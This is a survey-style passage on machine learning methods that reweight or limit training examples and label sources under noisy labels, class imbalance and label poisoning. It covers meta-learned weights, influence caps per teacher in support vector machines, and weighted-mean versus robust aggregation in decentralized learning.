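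One common remedy for rare classes is to give hard examples more weight, as AdaBoost does, but this conflicts with the remedy for false labels. *Neural Architecture Search of Sample Reweighting Networks for Complex Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers had therefore studied the two problems separately. Even MW-Net, which uses a small clean data set to learn how to weight examples and handles either problem well alone, had not been tested on both together.

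*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) keeps an exponential penalty but also gives each class the same total weight and caps the weight of any single example. These safeguards protect a small class as a whole, but not an unusual kind of example within a large class.

Equal class weights can also magnify the effect of false labels. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples belong to a rare class, the rest belong to a common one, and noise flips 1 per cent of labels. About 99 rare examples keep their label and about 99 common examples are mislabelled as rare, so half of the examples recorded as rare are false. If the two classes get equal weight, the 99 mislabelled examples hold 25 per cent of the total weight instead of 1 per cent, unless the exponential penalty has already reduced their weight.

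### Using a small trusted set

Other recent methods weight training examples by how training on them affects performance on a small set with trusted labels. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that raises an example's weight if a training step on it would reduce the loss on the trusted set and lowers the weight otherwise, keeping it between 0 and 1.

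They prove that training passes through three phases if the network is very wide and represents examples similarly within a class and differently across classes. First, the weights of true labels rise to 1 while those of false labels fall to 0. The weights then stay there while the network learns the trusted set. Finally, once the network fits that set well, the trusted examples provide almost no further signal, and false labels can regain weight. In a test on two classes of handwritten digits, this drift was small and slow, but it could still lead the network to learn false labels. The analysis suggests freezing the example weights once the loss on the trusted set levels off. The trusted set also needs to contain the rare kinds of examples, since the method judges each training example by its similarity to trusted ones.

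Zhang and colleagues also discuss a 2022 result by Zhai and colleagues that many reweighting schemes may end up no better than ordinary training if the network is large enough to fit every example and all the weights stay above zero. A small weight only delays such a network from learning a false label. The method with a trusted set can avoid this because its weights can reach exactly zero. The weights in multiplicative reweighting are always positive, so its benefit may depend on stopping training before the network memorises the false labels.

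*LiLAW* (2025) does not require a clean validation set. It compares the network's score for the recorded label with its highest score for any label, and turns this comparison into a weight using only three adjustable numbers. The weights are always positive.

### Limiting each teacher's influence

False labels often come from the same few people, so a learner may detect them more easily by judging the source than by judging each label. *Good Learners for Evil Teachers* (Dekel and Shamir, 2009) studies a training set divided among many teachers, some incompetent or malicious. Only one teacher labels each example, and the learner knows nothing about the teachers beforehand. The motivating example is a search engine that learns from clicks, some of which come from people trying to promote their own pages.

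The method modifies the support vector machine, a program that finds a boundary between two classes. Training gives each of the m examples an influence between 0 and 1/m. Examples well inside the correct side have no influence, while those on the wrong side have the maximum. If the boundary is good, many of a malicious teacher's examples will be on the wrong side, so the teacher's average influence will be unusually high.

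Dekel and Shamir therefore cap the average influence of each teacher's examples. For a teacher who labelled k examples, this average may exceed the overall average by at most c/(m√k), where c is chosen in advance. Like smooth boosting, their method protects against corrupted labels with a cap rather than a multiplicative penalty.

The analysis assumes that examples are assigned to teachers at random, that most of the data come from good teachers, and that bad teachers do not see the good teachers' examples. For 1,000 examples and 40 equally active teachers, ten of them bad, setting c = 3 gives at least a 93 per cent chance that the cap restricts no good teacher.

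The experiments used about 800,000 Reuters news articles and six tasks that each required telling two subjects apart. Of 100 teachers, between five and 40 reversed all their labels. The method consistently did at least as well as the ordinary support vector machine. With 40 bad teachers, it removed 80 per cent of the extra error they caused on three of the six tasks. A second version, which limits influence during training, worked better with few bad teachers than with many. When each teacher labelled only one topic, its advantage disappeared once more than 35 per cent of the labels were false.

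The cap does not stop an attacker who can open many accounts. An account that labels only one example has an allowance of c/m, and an example's influence is at most 1/m. The experiments use c = 1, so the cap has no effect on such accounts.

### When a plain average beats a robust rule

A method that treats unusual sources as unreliable can also discard honest ones. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in decentralized learning, where participants keep their data private. Each participant trains a model on its own data and combines it with the models it receives from its neighbours in a network. A robust rule discards or limits models that differ greatly from the rest. A weighted mean averages all the models, with weights that depend on the network's connections and not on past performance.

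In one experiment, ten participants each held images of a single digit, and one of them had false labels. An honest participant with only sevens produces a very different model from one with only twos, so a robust rule may treat honest models as attacks. The weighted mean stayed accurate on both networks tested, while five robust rules did much worse on one of the two.

Peng and colleagues prove that the mean's error is proportional to (δA)². Here δ is the share of poisoned participants in the whole network, and A limits how far false labels can push a participant's training step away from the honest average. For the best rules in a broad class of robust ones, the error is proportional to (δ_max · ξ)². δ_max is the largest share of poisoned models that any honest participant has to combine, and ξ measures how much honest participants' training steps differ. When their data differ enough,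 A and ξ are of similar size. The mean can then do better under any of three conditions:

- The share of poisoned participants is lower in the whole network than in some honest participant's neighbourhood.
- Removing the poisoned participants would split the honest ones into disconnected groups.
- The honest participants have few connections to one another, and some of them have a high share of poisoned neighbours.

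For example, if one of ten participants is poisoned, δ is 10 per cent. But if some honest participant combines only three models, one of them poisoned, δ_max is a third.

Experiments with MNIST and CIFAR-100 supported the theory when each participant held different classes. When participants received random, even shares of the data, the robust rules did about as well as the mean or better. When participants' data differed moderately, two robust rules were the most accurate on one of the three networks.

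The result also depends on the attacker changing only labels. The poisoned participants still follow the training procedure, which limits how much harm each can do. If a participant could send any model, A would be unbounded, and a single extreme model could ruin the average.
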